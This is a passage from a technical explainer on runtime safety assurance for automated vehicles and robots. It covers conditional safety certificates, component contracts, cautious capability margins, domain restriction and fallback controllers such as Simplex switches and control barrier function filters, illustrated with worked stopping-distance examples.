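- *Runtime evidence* is the yes-or-no result of a check during operation, for example whether the temperature is above a limit.
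- A Boolean function for each guarantee specifies which demands and evidence it requires.

Safety experts or an independent body check the argument behind each guarantee before the system goes into use, as they would for an ordinary certificate. During operation, the machines only have to work out which conditions are true.

The paper's example is a tractor pulling a round baler, which rolls up rows of cut hay or straw. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale is large enough, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it. If the tractor then pulled away by itself, it could injure someone standing nearby. A farmer might combine a tractor, a baler, a control terminal and a scanner that measures the rows, all from different manufacturers. At the time of the paper, such products worked only in fixed pairs of tractor and implement that their manufacturers had analysed together.

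In the example, the baler's manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole combination. How reliably the machines must prevent the tractor from pulling away depends on where they are. Near houses, the analysis assumes bystanders are at risk for 1–10% of the operating time, which calls for level d in the agricultural safety standard ISO 25119. Elsewhere it assumes 0.1–1%, and the less strict level c is enough. The baler therefore has three guarantees. The best allows full automation anywhere, the middle one allows it only in certain areas, and the default, which is always available, excludes automatic steering and pulling away from a standstill.

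The evaluation starts with systems that depend on no others, such as the scanner. They check their runtime evidence, determine their guarantees and pass them up the chain to the baler, which compares the guarantees it receives with its demands and selects the best guarantee whose conditions are all true. If the tractor can guarantee only level c, for example, the baler can still use full automation in an open field, because the satellite position and a map provide evidence that no houses are near. At the edge of a village that evidence is missing, so the baler can offer only its default guarantee.

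This is a worked example, not a field trial, and the paper assumes that the machines can determine their location safely. Schneider and colleagues return to the baler in their 2024 paper on dynamic risk management and stress that safe machines do not automatically make a safe combination. The tractor's manufacturer can guarantee how the tractor responds to commands, but only someone who has analysed the whole baling operation can determine how a weaker guarantee from the tractor affects the risk to a bystander. One system therefore has to be in charge for as long as the machines work together.

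### A certificate for the car

The same scheme works inside a single car. In the illustrative certificate below, the detector, the brakes and the car as a whole each have two guarantees. The distances in the last two rows come from the stopping-distance formula, with a delay of 1 s and a buffer of 5 m, and are rounded up.

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Detector finds pedestrians within 45 m | Lens clean AND visibility at least 100 m |
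| Detector finds pedestrians within 25 m | Lens at most lightly dirty AND visibility at least 100 m |
| Brakes achieve 6 m/s² | No brake fault AND road dry |
| Brakes achieve 3.5 m/s² | No brake fault AND no ice |
| Car can stop from 50 km/h | Detection within at least 35 m AND braking of at least 6 m/s² |
| Car can stop from 30 km/h | Detection within at least 24 m AND braking of at least 3.5 m/s² |

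On a clear, dry day with a clean lens, the detector guarantees 45 m and the brakes 6 m/s², which meets both conditions for 50 km/h. When the lens gets lightly dirty, "Lens clean" becomes false and the detector can guarantee only 25 m. This is less than the 35 m required for 50 km/h but more than the 24 m required for 30 km/h, so the car's guarantee drops to 30 km/h. If the lens gets dirtier still, the car can guarantee neither speed and needs a fallback.

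For the same dirty lens, the graph gave a speed of 44 km/h. The certificate is more restrictive because it has no level between 30 and 50 km/h. Engineers could add levels, but each one needs its own safety argument. The certificate's advantage is that engineers have checked combinations of conditions in advance, so the guarantee of 30 km/h still holds if the road gets wet while the lens is dirty.

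A yes-or-no condition also leaves out how uncertain the car's checks are. If a guarantee depends on five checks and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 95%. Schneider and colleagues say ConSerts could be extended to calculate with probabilities.

### Contracts between components

A ConSert is one kind of contract. Engineers can also use contracts in a mathematical proof about the whole system. In Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, a contract lists a component's inputs and outputs, its assumptions and its guarantees. The basic proof rule has two premises and a conclusion:

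1. Component M₁ guarantees property q if property p holds.
2. Component M₂ always guarantees p.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together always guarantee q.

Phan and colleagues applied this to a small ground rover that must never run out of power. Its mission-planning component sends it back to the last power station when the battery gets low. The planner decides when to do this based on the navigation component's guarantee that the way back will take no more energy than the way out. A rover that left the station with 100 units of charge must therefore turn back before using 50, with some allowance for the time until the next decision.

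Only the navigation component's fallback controller provides this guarantee, because the primary controller might take a longer route back. When mission planning selects a return, navigation must also switch to its fallback controller. If each component switched based only on its own conditions, the rover could be stranded. The contract makes this dependence explicit. It also lets engineers analyse each component against its contract instead of analysing every combination of controllers, which for ten components with two controllers each would be 1,024 combinations.

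With this method, Phan and colleagues proved that the rover never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle. The proof assumes that the components' computing time is negligible, which would be unsafe to assume for a car with a large neural network.

In the car, the braking function could guarantee a stop from 50 km/h, assuming the detector finds pedestrians at a range of at least 35 m. The detector guarantees 45 m, assuming the lens is clean. The proof is incomplete because no component can guarantee a clean lens. The contracts therefore depend on a condition in the outside world, which a monitor has to check during operation.

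### Contracts for foundation models

Contracts are harder to write when a component is a *foundation model*, a large model trained on very broad data, such as one that answers questions about images. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed contracts for such components as part of a research agenda that came out of a seminar. The agenda describes work to be done rather than a complete system that has been built and tested.

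They want a perception component that outputs a label such as "pedestrian" to also give the evidence for it, where and when it is valid, how uncertain it is and the conditions under which it is reliable. The contract would list assumptions about things like sensor quality, weather and response time. If an assumption fails, an observation is missing, the uncertainty is too high or the results contradict each other, the component should report the status "unknown" or "degraded".

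Suppose a foundation model judges whether a person at the kerb is about to cross, and low sun blinds the camera. If the model outputs only its most likely answer, "waiting", the planner cannot distinguish this from an answer based on a clear view. If it outputs "unknown", the planner can assume the person will cross. The planner's contract has to specify this response, because the "unknown" output would be useless if the planner treated it like "nobody there".

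The proposal helps only when the component can recognise that its output is doubtful. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the description of the scene omits a pedestrian, all later reasoning can be formally correct but still rely on an inaccurate description. They also list as an open problem how to extend contract-based proofs to perception that is right only with some probability. For now, the most practical benefit may be in updates. If engineers can show that a new version of a model meets the same contract, they may not have to verify the whole car again, though this is difficult to show for a foundation model.

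### How the methods fail

| | Capability graph | ConSert | Contracts with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it expresses | How well the system can perform a manoeuvre, as a grade or a physical quantity | Which of several prepared guarantees holds now | A property that the components together always satisfy |
| Who supplies the numbers | Experts, or engineers who measure how components affect each other | Safety engineers, who set the limits in advance | Engineers who model the components, or test them if they are learned |
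| Typical error | A missing dependency or a wrong rule for combining levels | A condition that nobody foresaw | A false assumption or an inaccurate model |

All three depend on someone having thought of the relevant conditions. If another driver bumps the parked car and tilts its camera slightly upwards, the lens is still clean and the image is still sharp, so the certificate still allows 50 km/h. The graph and the contracts also miss the problem unless they include the camera's alignment. One partial remedy is to check the result as well as the conditions. If the detector keeps confirming pedestrians later than its guarantee implies, something is wrong, whatever the cause. But the car has to meet several pedestrians before this becomes clear.

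A wrong rule for combining faults can also make the car overestimate what it can do. The speeds below come from the same formula as before, with the wet road reducing braking to 3.5 m/s².

| Condition | Detection distance | Braking | Highest speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 45 m | 6 m/s² | 60 km/h |
| Dirty lens | 30 m | 6 m/s² | 44 km/h |
| Wet road | 45 m | 3.5 m/s² | 49 km/h |
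| Dirty lens and wet road | 30 m | 3.5 m/s² | 37 km/h |

A monitor that took the lowest speed allowed for any single fault would permit 44 km/h on the wet road with the dirty lens. The car would then need 39 m to stop, including the buffer, but would detect pedestrians only within 30 m. A rule that takes the worst of four grades has the same weakness. If detection and braking are both graded "probably bad" with certainty, the manoeuvre gets the same grade as it would if only one of them were. Taking the minimum is correct when the limits are separate, for example when the car can stop from 44 km/h but can steer safely only up to 40 km/h. When two faults affect the same distance, the car has to recalculate that distance with both faults included.

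Hidden dependence between components matters most when one is supposed to back up another. Assuming independence can make the backup look far better than it is, as with the two sensors that both failed in fog. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of pedestrians, and there is no evidence that their misses are independent, engineers can claim only that both miss the same pedestrian at most 1% of the time, which is no better than one sensor alone.

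In 2017, Nolte and colleagues proposed storing, with each combined performance measure, a history of the measures that went into it, so that software can avoid combining correlated measures. This works only for dependencies that someone has recorded, so it would miss a shared power supply left out of the graph.

When all components must work, adding their probabilities of failure gives an upper bound on the probability that any of them fails, whether or not the failures are independent. If the detector fails to meet its guarantee in at most 1% of approaches and the brakes fail to meet theirs in at most 0.1%, at least one of them fails in at most 1.1% of approaches. When two components back each other up, the lower of their two probabilities is a safe upper bound on the probability that both fail, and should be used until tests of both together justify a smaller one.

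## Comparing capability with requirement and choosing a response

Suppose fog on a wet road cuts the detector's range to 30 m. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car needs a range of 52.1 m, so its margin is −22.1 m and it has to respond. Calculating the margin is easy, but making sure that both numbers apply to the same conditions is harder, and finding a response that takes effect before the car reaches a pedestrian is harder still.

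### Making the two sides comparable

Capability and requirement must describe the same quantity, in the same units, for the same context and moment. A mismatch in quantity is easy to overlook when both are in metres. Suppose engineers recorded the distance at which the detector first finds a person in a single image, but the software acts only after three more images confirm the detection. If the stopping formula also omits the 0.3 seconds this takes, the calculated margin is 4.5 m too large at 15 m/s. Capability and requirement must also use the same standard of reliability. A range that the detector achieves in 95% of approaches, however long, doesn't satisfy a requirement of 99.9%.

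The car cannot compare a recall of 0.65, or the prototype's score of 54%, with a distance. The capability and the requirement must also apply to the same conditions, because one condition can affect both. Rain lengthens the stopping distance and can also hide pedestrians, so the car should not compare a detection range recorded on dry roads with a requirement for wet roads.

The system should compare capability with requirement as predicted for the time when a response will have taken effect. Suppose the detector's range on the wet road is still 60 m but is shrinking by 5 m every second as the fog thickens. The margin at 15 m/s is now +7.9 m. If slowing down takes 3.4 seconds, the range will be 43 m by then, and a car that kept its speed would have a margin of −9.1 m.

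### Testing the cautious end of each estimate

An estimate based on few observations can be far too high by chance, so the car should compare the requirement with a lower bound on the capability instead of the average. The table applies this to the detection counts that Herd and colleagues published for people in three situations, with an invented requirement that the detector find at least 60% of the people. The bounds are approximate one-sided 95% bounds, so the method gives too high a value in about one test in twenty.

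| Situation | People found | Share found | Lower bound | Meets 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.65 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Rainy, night | 218 of 375 | 0.58 | 0.54 | No |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.23 | About 0.1 | No |

With a requirement of 0.60, the average would have given the same three answers as the lower bound. With a requirement of 0.55, the rainy night would pass on its average but fail on its lower bound. More data could settle that case, since the bound would rise to 0.55 if the detector found the same share of about 670 people. No amount of data is likely to raise the bound to 0.60, because the average is already below that. The average and the bound differ most when there is very little evidence. For example, a detector that has found five people out of five has an average of 1 but a lower bound of only 0.55.

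Even these bounds are somewhat optimistic, because they treat every person as an independent trial. A real requirement would also be much stricter than 0.60.

The requirement is uncertain as well. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes brake tests on a single disk and pad, so that any variation came from operating conditions and not from the design. It lists temperature, surface contamination and how well the brake is run in among the things that change its friction substantially. The deceleration a in the stopping formula is therefore an estimate too, and the car needs a value that it can rely on:

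cautious margin = lower bound on capability − upper bound on requirement

On a dry road at 15 m/s, the best estimates of 45 m for the range and 6 m/s² for the braking give a margin of +6.2 m. If the engineers can vouch for only 41 m and 5 m/s², the requirement rises to 42.5 m and the cautious margin is −1.5 m. Two fairly small corrections are together enough to make a comfortable margin negative.

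A car can recover some of this by measuring more. Koopman and colleagues suggest it could occasionally apply its brakes just to check that they still work as well as before, although they say finding the right amount of self-testing needs much more work.

### How far ahead the car must know

The speed formula that gave the top level of the capability graph also gives the speed limit for the fog. With a range of 30 m, a delay of 1 s, braking of 3.5 m/s² and a buffer of 5 m, the limit is 10.2 m/s (37 km/h), the same as for the dirty lens on a wet road. The car has to be at this speed when it enters the fog. If it is travelling at v₀, needs to reach v₁, reacts after a delay t and then slows gently at a rate c, it covers

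L = v₀·t + (v₀² − v₁²)/(2c)

With a delay of 1 s and slowing at 2 m/s², getting from 15 to 10.2 m/s takes 3.4 seconds and 45 m: 15 m before the car begins to slow and 30 m while it does. It must therefore recognise the fog at least 45 m before the edge. (For simplicity, this assumes that the detector's range drops to 30 m exactly at the edge.)

If the car relies on a fog sensor that measures only the surrounding air, it enters the fog at 15 m/s and drives the first 45 m with a negative margin. If a pedestrian is standing 30 m ahead as the car enters, it travels 15 m before the brakes act, slows over the remaining 15 m of wet road, and hits her at 11 m/s (39 km/h). This happens even though the detector and the brakes both work as well as anyone could expect in those conditions.

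Braking at the full 3.5 m/s² would reduce the 45 m to 32 m. This is worth doing when the warning comes late, but it is a poor routine response because it uses all the grip that is reliably available and gives drivers behind less time to react.

The other solution is to approach more slowly. Rearranging the formula for L gives the highest speed at which the car may approach a place where fog is possible, if it still slows at only 2 m/s².

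| Distance at which the car recognises fog | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 10.2 m/s (37 km/h) |
| 20 m | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) |
| 30 m | 13.1 m/s (47 km/h) |
| 45 m | 15.0 m/s (54 km/h) |

A roadside sensor that reports fog 45 m ahead restores the full speed, although it doesn't improve the detector at all.

### Choosing among the responses

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes two options for a vehicle that can no longer meet the requirements that follow from its operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle can continue in a degraded way, or it can perform a manoeuvre that ends in a *minimal risk condition*, such as standing still at the side of the road. The table lists several ways to continue, roughly in order of how much they restrict the vehicle's operation.

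| Response | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A capability that is weaker but still known | Needs time and distance to take effect |
| Widen distances | Weaker braking, or uncertainty about the car ahead | Other drivers may fill the gap |
| Forbid certain manoeuvres | The loss of one skill, such as seeing to the rear | May block the planned route |
| Restrict the domain | A fault that will last for the rest of the trip | The car may already be outside the smaller domain |
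| Hand over to a person | An ambiguous situation with plenty of time | The person may not be ready |
| Stop | Cases where nothing milder restores the margin | A stationary car can itself be a hazard |

Slowing down comes first because it helps even when the estimates are wrong. It shortens the stopping distance whatever the detector's true range is, and it makes any collision less severe. Koopman and colleagues note that below 20 km/h a car can stop very quickly and is much less likely to kill a pedestrian it hits. But if the range falls to 5 m, which is no more than the buffer, the formula gives a speed of zero and the car has to stop.

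Widening the distance to the car ahead can take a lot of room. In Koopman and colleagues' calculations for two cars at 25 m/s, where the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), the rear car needs a gap of 40.5 m if its own brakes are guaranteed to deliver at least 0.6 g, and 100.1 m if they are guaranteed to deliver only 0.3 g. A larger gap also doesn't protect someone who steps out from between parked cars, so in the fog example it can only supplement a lower speed.

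Nolte and colleagues use sets to describe how manoeuvres are ruled out. One set contains the actions that the surroundings permit, another contains those that the car's remaining capabilities permit, and the car may choose only actions in both. For example, a lorry stopped ahead rules out keeping speed, and losing the view to the rear rules out changing lanes, but braking is still in both sets. If faults and traffic together left no action in both sets, the car would need a fallback that doesn't depend on this choice.

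In the same paper, Nolte and colleagues consider avoiding degraded driving altogether by backing up every sensor, computer and actuator with one of a different design, so that no single failure reduces performance. They think this is unlikely because of its cost and the physical limits of sensors. The car would still have to monitor whether it was inside its ODD.

### Restricting the domain

Lowering the maximum speed is a suitable response to a fog bank that the car will leave in a few minutes. A camera failure in the middle of a trip lasts longer and affects where the car may go next. For such failures, *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed the *restricted operational domain*, the part of the ODD in which the car can still drive safely with its remaining capabilities.

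Nolte and colleagues describe the design as having four parts. Health monitors report the state of the car's subsystems, and a manager uses these reports to determine how far the ODD must shrink. A separate monitor checks whether the car is inside the reduced domain, and a supervisor chooses the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre. The manager can work quickly because engineers have done most of the work beforehand. According to Jatzkowski and colleagues, the engineers define one or more degraded modes for each subsystem and link each mode to restrictions of the ODD.

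For the car with the pedestrian detector, a dirty lens might put the camera into a degraded mode that excludes night driving, fog and roads with a limit above 40 km/h. If this happens at noon in a residential street, the car is still inside its restricted domain and can finish the trip if it avoids faster roads and arrives before dark. If it happens at night, the car is outside that domain and the supervisor has to act at once. A design that always stopped for a dirty lens would also stop the car in the first case, where stopping is unnecessary.

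Test results, as well as faults, can lead to a restriction. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting deployment in fog at dawn or dusk until there is more evidence.

Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a proof-of-concept implementation of the approach on the university's research vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) takes up the idea and notes that a vehicle in a degraded mode may still complete its mission, which is the main argument for it. The weakness of the approach is that the links between degraded modes and restrictions can be wrong, like the rules in a capability graph, and combinations of faults need their own links. Nolte and colleagues add that the 2018 paper left open how the monitoring results should influence the algorithms that drive the car.

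### Handing over and stopping

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what a person must learn from the machine in a handover: its current state and task, the hazard, its limitations, the available actions and the time left. The person also needs training and physical access to the controls. The system should record whether they took over, since otherwise the person and the system may each expect the other to act. If the handover takes ten seconds, the car travels 150 m at 15 m/s, more than three times the distance it needs to slow down for the fog by itself. People are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped car may drive on after someone has cleaned the lens.

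Stopping is often the safe choice when everything else fails, but the same survey points out that a robot may be balancing, supporting a person or holding something dangerous when it is told to stop. A car that stops in its lane in thick fog becomes an obstacle that the next driver may see too late. The car may have to drive slowly to a lay-by first, which it can do only if some detection and steering still work. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites earlier research in which the timing of such a manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stopped both affected safety after a fault.

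Koopman and colleagues also plan for outside events forcing a car out of its ODD. They propose one or more defensive regions in which the car stays as safe as it can. In most of these regions it would stop, but engineers can prepare more specific behaviour for failures they have identified in advance.

So the car should take the mildest response that brings the cautious margin back above zero before the deadline. With 60 m of warning, slowing gently is enough for the fog, but with no warning the car has to brake hard immediately.

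### Thresholds, false alarms and late alarms

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that engineers specify, for each condition they monitor, the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For the fog, the assumption is that the detector's range covers the required distance. The signal might be an estimate, updated every second, of visibility over the next 60 m of road, and the response might be to limit the car's speed to 10.2 m/s before it reaches the edge of the fog. The car has the authority to resolve the event because no person could react in time.

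If the car slowed down whenever the margin fell below zero and sped up whenever it rose above zero, small fluctuations around zero would keep changing its speed. *Hysteresis* prevents this by using two thresholds. On the wet road, where driving at 15 m/s requires a detection range of 52.1 m, the car might impose the lower speed limit when the detector's range drops below 54 m and lift it only after the range has been at least 58 m for ten seconds. Between the two thresholds, the car keeps whichever limit is in force.

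To decide whether to lift the limit, the car has to use the requirement at the speed it would return to. In the fog, its margin is positive only because it has slowed down: at 30 km/h it needs about 23 m, so a range of 30 m leaves almost 7 m. A rule that let it speed up whenever the current margin exceeded 5 m would send it back to 15 m/s, where its margin is −22.1 m.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation, but this delays the response. Suppose the visibility sensor reports once a second and wrongly indicates fog in 1% of its readings. If one reading triggers the response, the car slows down unnecessarily about every 100 seconds. If the response requires two in a row, and the errors are independent, this happens about once in three hours. The car travels 15 m in the extra second, so the sensor must first report the fog from 60 m away instead of 45 m. If the errors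 come in clusters, for instance because of spray from a lorry, the second reading helps much less.

A false alarm delays the passengers and may surprise the driver behind if the car brakes for no visible reason, but a late alarm can lead to a death. If engineers judged driving on with a negative margin to be 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily (an invented ratio), the car should slow down as soon as the probability of a negative margin exceeds about one in a thousand. This favours acting on the first reading, but gently. The car can stop accelerating and take a second reading, which does little harm if the alarm was false, and start braking if the second reading confirms it.

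A system should be slower to lift a restriction than to impose one. According to the survey, it should resume normal operation only once the cause has gone, and should limit repeated automatic attempts to recover. If a car's camera has failed and recovered three times in ten minutes, it probably has a loose connection, so the car should not start relying on it again just because it produces another good image.

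### The dispute over relaxing limits

So far the car has used its estimates mostly to drive more cautiously. It could also use them to drive faster when conditions look good, but engineers disagree about how much to allow this.

If designers set a single speed limit for the worst conditions in the car's ODD, which includes wet roads and fog, the car could never exceed 10.2 m/s. A 10 km trip would take 16 minutes instead of 11. Schneider and colleagues argue that overly cautious driving doesn't necessarily make traffic safer and may make it less safe. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a street lined with parked cars. If automated cars assumed that a child behind each one would step out at the worst possible moment, traffic would be constantly gridlocked.

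They also show that a worst-case limit rests on assumptions. In their example, a car follows another at a large distance into a steep, icy valley. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the car behind it at the bottom. A designer who sets a fixed following distance assumes that such events will not happen.

The objection to relaxing limits is that safety then depends on the estimate. Suppose that 2% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog on a wet road, and that the monitor mistakes 1% of these for clear conditions. In one encounter out of 5,000, the car will be travelling at 15 m/s with a margin of −22.1 m. Under the fixed limit, this error would have no effect. Relaxing the limit therefore turns the monitor from a convenience into a safety-critical component. Koopman and colleagues make the same point about a local weather service,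 which becomes safety-critical once a car relies on it for its braking distance.

Their own proposal is to prove safety separately in each small region of the ODD, and they accept that safety then depends on choosing the right region. They keep probability distributions out of the safety formula because including them could destroy much of the value of having a proof. They also criticize calling a value the worst case when it is only probably the worst, because this hides the uncertainty. Their division makes clear which part needs statistical evidence, but it doesn't make that evidence easier to collect.

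Schneider and colleagues reply that the conventionally built last layer of defence is still responsible for safety, and that the estimates only adjust the layers above it. Whether this is enough depends on the speeds the upper layers allow.

Suppose the last layer is an emergency brake with its own sensor, which reliably detects people within 25 m even in fog and acts after 0.3 seconds. (These values are again illustrative, and this calculation leaves out the buffer.) On a dry road, it can stop the car in time from speeds up to 15.6 m/s, which is enough for a speed limit of 15 m/s. On a wet road, the maximum is 12.2 m/s. If the monitor misclassifies the wet road as dry and the car drives at 15 m/s, the car hits the pedestrian at 9 m/s (32 km/h) even though the emergency brake works perfectly. The water that caused the monitor's error also lengthened the stopping distance of the emergency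 brake, which was meant to protect against such errors.

The reply therefore holds up to 12.2 m/s, which is 20% faster than the fixed limit of 10.2 m/s. Below 12.2 m/s, the car can relax its limits in line with its estimates, because the last layer can correct an error even under the worst permitted conditions, provided engineers have proved that it works. Above 12.2 m/s, the last layer makes a collision less severe but cannot be relied on to prevent it, so engineers who want the extra speed have to show that the estimate of the road surface is as dependable as the brake.

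## Fallback controllers and the conditions for switching to them

Slowing down and other mild responses leave the primary controller in command. When they are too slow or too weak, a fallback controller must take over while it can still succeed. An emergency brake that engages 5 m before a pedestrian cannot stop a car travelling at 15 m/s in time. Engineers therefore have to establish whether the fallback controller could keep the system safe from every state it might be in.

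### Allowed and recoverable states

The *state* x is the list of quantities that matter for safety, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. Engineers write each safety constraint as a function φᵢ(x) that must not be negative. The *allowed set* contains all states that meet every constraint at this instant:

A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 m apart. At 31 m their state is allowed, even if they are closing so fast that no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. The *recoverable set* leaves out such states. If x(t) is the state after a time t under the fallback controller, starting from x, then

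R = {x : x(t) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0}

Hobbs and colleagues call A the constraint set and R a safe set. They also describe R as forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in R and follows the fallback controller never leaves it. R depends on the fallback controller. The largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve is the viability kernel, and a simple fallback controller's set is usually smaller.

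In each control cycle, the decision module then works as follows.

1. It receives a command from the primary controller.
2. It predicts the state that this command would lead to by the end of the cycle.
3. If that state is in R, it passes the command on.
4. If not, it gives command to the fallback controller.

Suppose the system starts in R. If the decision module accepts a command, the next state is in R because the module checked that it would be. If the module rejects the command, the fallback controller keeps the system in R. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle, so the system is always in R and therefore always in A. This argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so it holds for a neural network, a human pilot or a program designed to cause a crash.

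The argument holds only if the model that predicts the next state is correct, the estimate of the current state is trustworthy, the fallback controller works, and the decision module finishes its calculation on time.

### A car in front of a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate these sets with a car driving straight at a wall. Let s be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest available braking. The fallback controller brakes at a until the car stands still, which takes a distance of v²/(2a). The state is therefore recoverable if

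h = s − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

where h is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in the allowed set, because it has not hit anything yet, but it is far outside the recoverable set.

In this example, the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s² without delay. The car starts 40 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the primary controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s². Without intervention, the car would hit the wall after 3.1 seconds at 16 m/s (58 km/h).

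A Simplex decision module that checks ten times a second accepts this command for 1.9 seconds. By then the car is 17.4 m from the wall, traveling at 13.8 m/s, and needs 15.9 m to stop. Another tenth of a second of acceleration would leave it 16.0 m from the wall, but it would need 16.3 m to stop. The module therefore rejects the command and switches to the fallback controller, which brakes at 6 m/s² and stops the car 1.5 m from the wall.

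A *control barrier function* (CBF) filter changes the primary controller's command as little as it can instead of replacing it. The function here is h, which changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a)

where u is the commanded acceleration. Under full braking, u is −a and h stays constant. The filter requires that dh/dt ≥ −γh, so the spare distance may shrink by at most a fraction γ of itself per second. Solving for u gives

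u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The filter passes on the primary controller's command or this limit, whichever is lower. When h reaches zero, the limit is −a, which the brakes can deliver, so a permitted command always exists. A system with several controls must solve an optimisation problem, usually a quadratic program, in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the desired one.

If γ is 1 per second, the limit starts at 13 m/s², well above the commanded 2 m/s². After 1.05 seconds it drops below 2 m/s² and the filter begins to intervene.

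| | Simplex switch | CBF filter |
|---|---|---|
| First change to the command | After 1.9 s, 17 m from the wall | After 1.05 s, 28 m from the wall |
| Strongest braking | 6 m/s², immediately | About 4.5 m/s², reached gradually |
| Result | Car stops 1.5 m from the wall | Car creeps towards the wall, ever more slowly |

The filter brakes more gently because it starts earlier. With γ at 4 per second, it would not start until 1.74 seconds and would have to brake harder. The calculation also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter holds each command for a whole cycle and needs a small buffer to compensate.

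The next table shows how much each premise of the argument matters by giving the result for the Simplex switch in the wall example when only that premise fails.

| Premise | Example of a failure | Speed at which the car hits the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The road is wet, so the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s² | 8.3 m/s |
| Trustworthy state estimate | The wall is 2 m closer than the car's sensors indicate | 2.4 m/s |
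| Working fallback controller | The brakes fail and the car rolls on | 13.8 m/s |
| Computation on time | The decision comes one cycle late | 2.0 m/s |

A car in traffic has to be able to stop within its detector's reliable range, because a pedestrian may be standing just beyond it. The recoverable states are therefore those in which the detector's margin is not negative, since an emergency stop would then avoid hitting a stationary pedestrian.

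### When to hand control back

The decision module also needs a rule for ending an intervention. An unlatched switch returns command to the primary controller as soon as that controller's next command passes the check. In the wall example, this happens after the car has braked for half a second and slowed to 10.8 m/s. The primary controller then makes the car accelerate for a tenth of a second, the next check fails, and the car brakes at full force again. This rapid switching, called chattering, is unpleasant for passengers and wears out brakes and motors.

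A latched switch keeps the fallback controller in command until a separate condition is met, such as the car stopping or a person resetting the system. This prevents chattering, but may keep the primary controller out of use for longer than necessary.

Researchers disagree about which designs chatter. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switches and consider CBF filters smooth. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, count chattering among the drawbacks of the filters and see the Simplex architecture as an alternative. In the wall example, the filter's output is smooth because the distance measurement is exact. If the measurement is noisy, the filter's limit fluctuates with it, and a car near the boundary will alternate between braking and accelerating. A switch with a good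 release rule can avoid this. The release rule and the noise in the state estimate probably affect chattering more than the choice between a switch and a filter.

### Other ways to intervene

A short formula describes the recoverable set in the wall example, but most systems have no such formula. One option is to calculate a region of recoverable states in advance and store it, so the decision module only has to look up whether a state is inside. To keep the calculation manageable, engineers often settle for a region much smaller than the true recoverable set.

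The alternative is to simulate the fallback controller in every cycle. The simulation can't run forever, so it has to end in a *backup set*, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. If the simulated path stays in the allowed set and ends in the backup set, the state is recoverable. This method works for complicated systems and adapts easily when the surroundings change, but a small error at the start can grow more over a longer simulated path.

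A single simulated path also does not account for uncertainty. *Online reachability* does so by calculating all the states the system could reach, given the possible disturbances. The calculated sets grow too large because of the wrapping effect. If the reachable states form a curved shape and the software encloses them in a box, the next step starts from the whole box, including corners the system could never reach. After many steps, the calculated set may touch an obstacle that the real system would miss by a wide margin. More precise shapes reduce this error but take longer to compute, and a result is useless if it arrives after the cycle ends.

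*Blended control* mixes the two commands in proportions that depend on the state:

u = (1 − σ)·u_primary + σ·u_fallback

As the system approaches danger, σ rises from 0 to 1. The transition is smooth, but a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, point out that sudden switching can itself cause harm, since a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute can make the patient dizzy. They instead blended the outputs of the neural network and the fallback controller, using reinforcement learning to choose the proportions. In tests on an indoor track, a small remote-controlled car ran off 60% less often with this method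 than under its neural network alone. They recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations of a constraint, which excludes protecting pedestrians.

| | Guarantee | Conservatism | Computing cost in operation | Chattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch with a stored set | Proof, if the premises hold | High if the stored set is much too small | Very low | Likely without a latch or two thresholds |
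| CBF filter | Proof, if a permitted command always exists | Intervenes early but gently | An optimisation in every cycle | Low in theory, but noise can cause it |
| Online reachability | A new proof in every cycle | Low for short predictions, higher for long ones | High and hard to limit | Depends on the release rule |
| Blended control | Hard to prove | May involve the fallback too early | Depends on how σ is chosen | Low |

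The condition in the second row is hard to meet, because finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system with limited brakes or motors is still an open problem. Constraints can also conflict, so that no command satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want a fallback controller behind the filter. For a car with one obstacle and a simple braking manoeuvre, a switch with a stored set is easier to verify than the filter, and passengers will tolerate hard braking if it is rare enough.

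### Recoverable sets that depend on the path ahead

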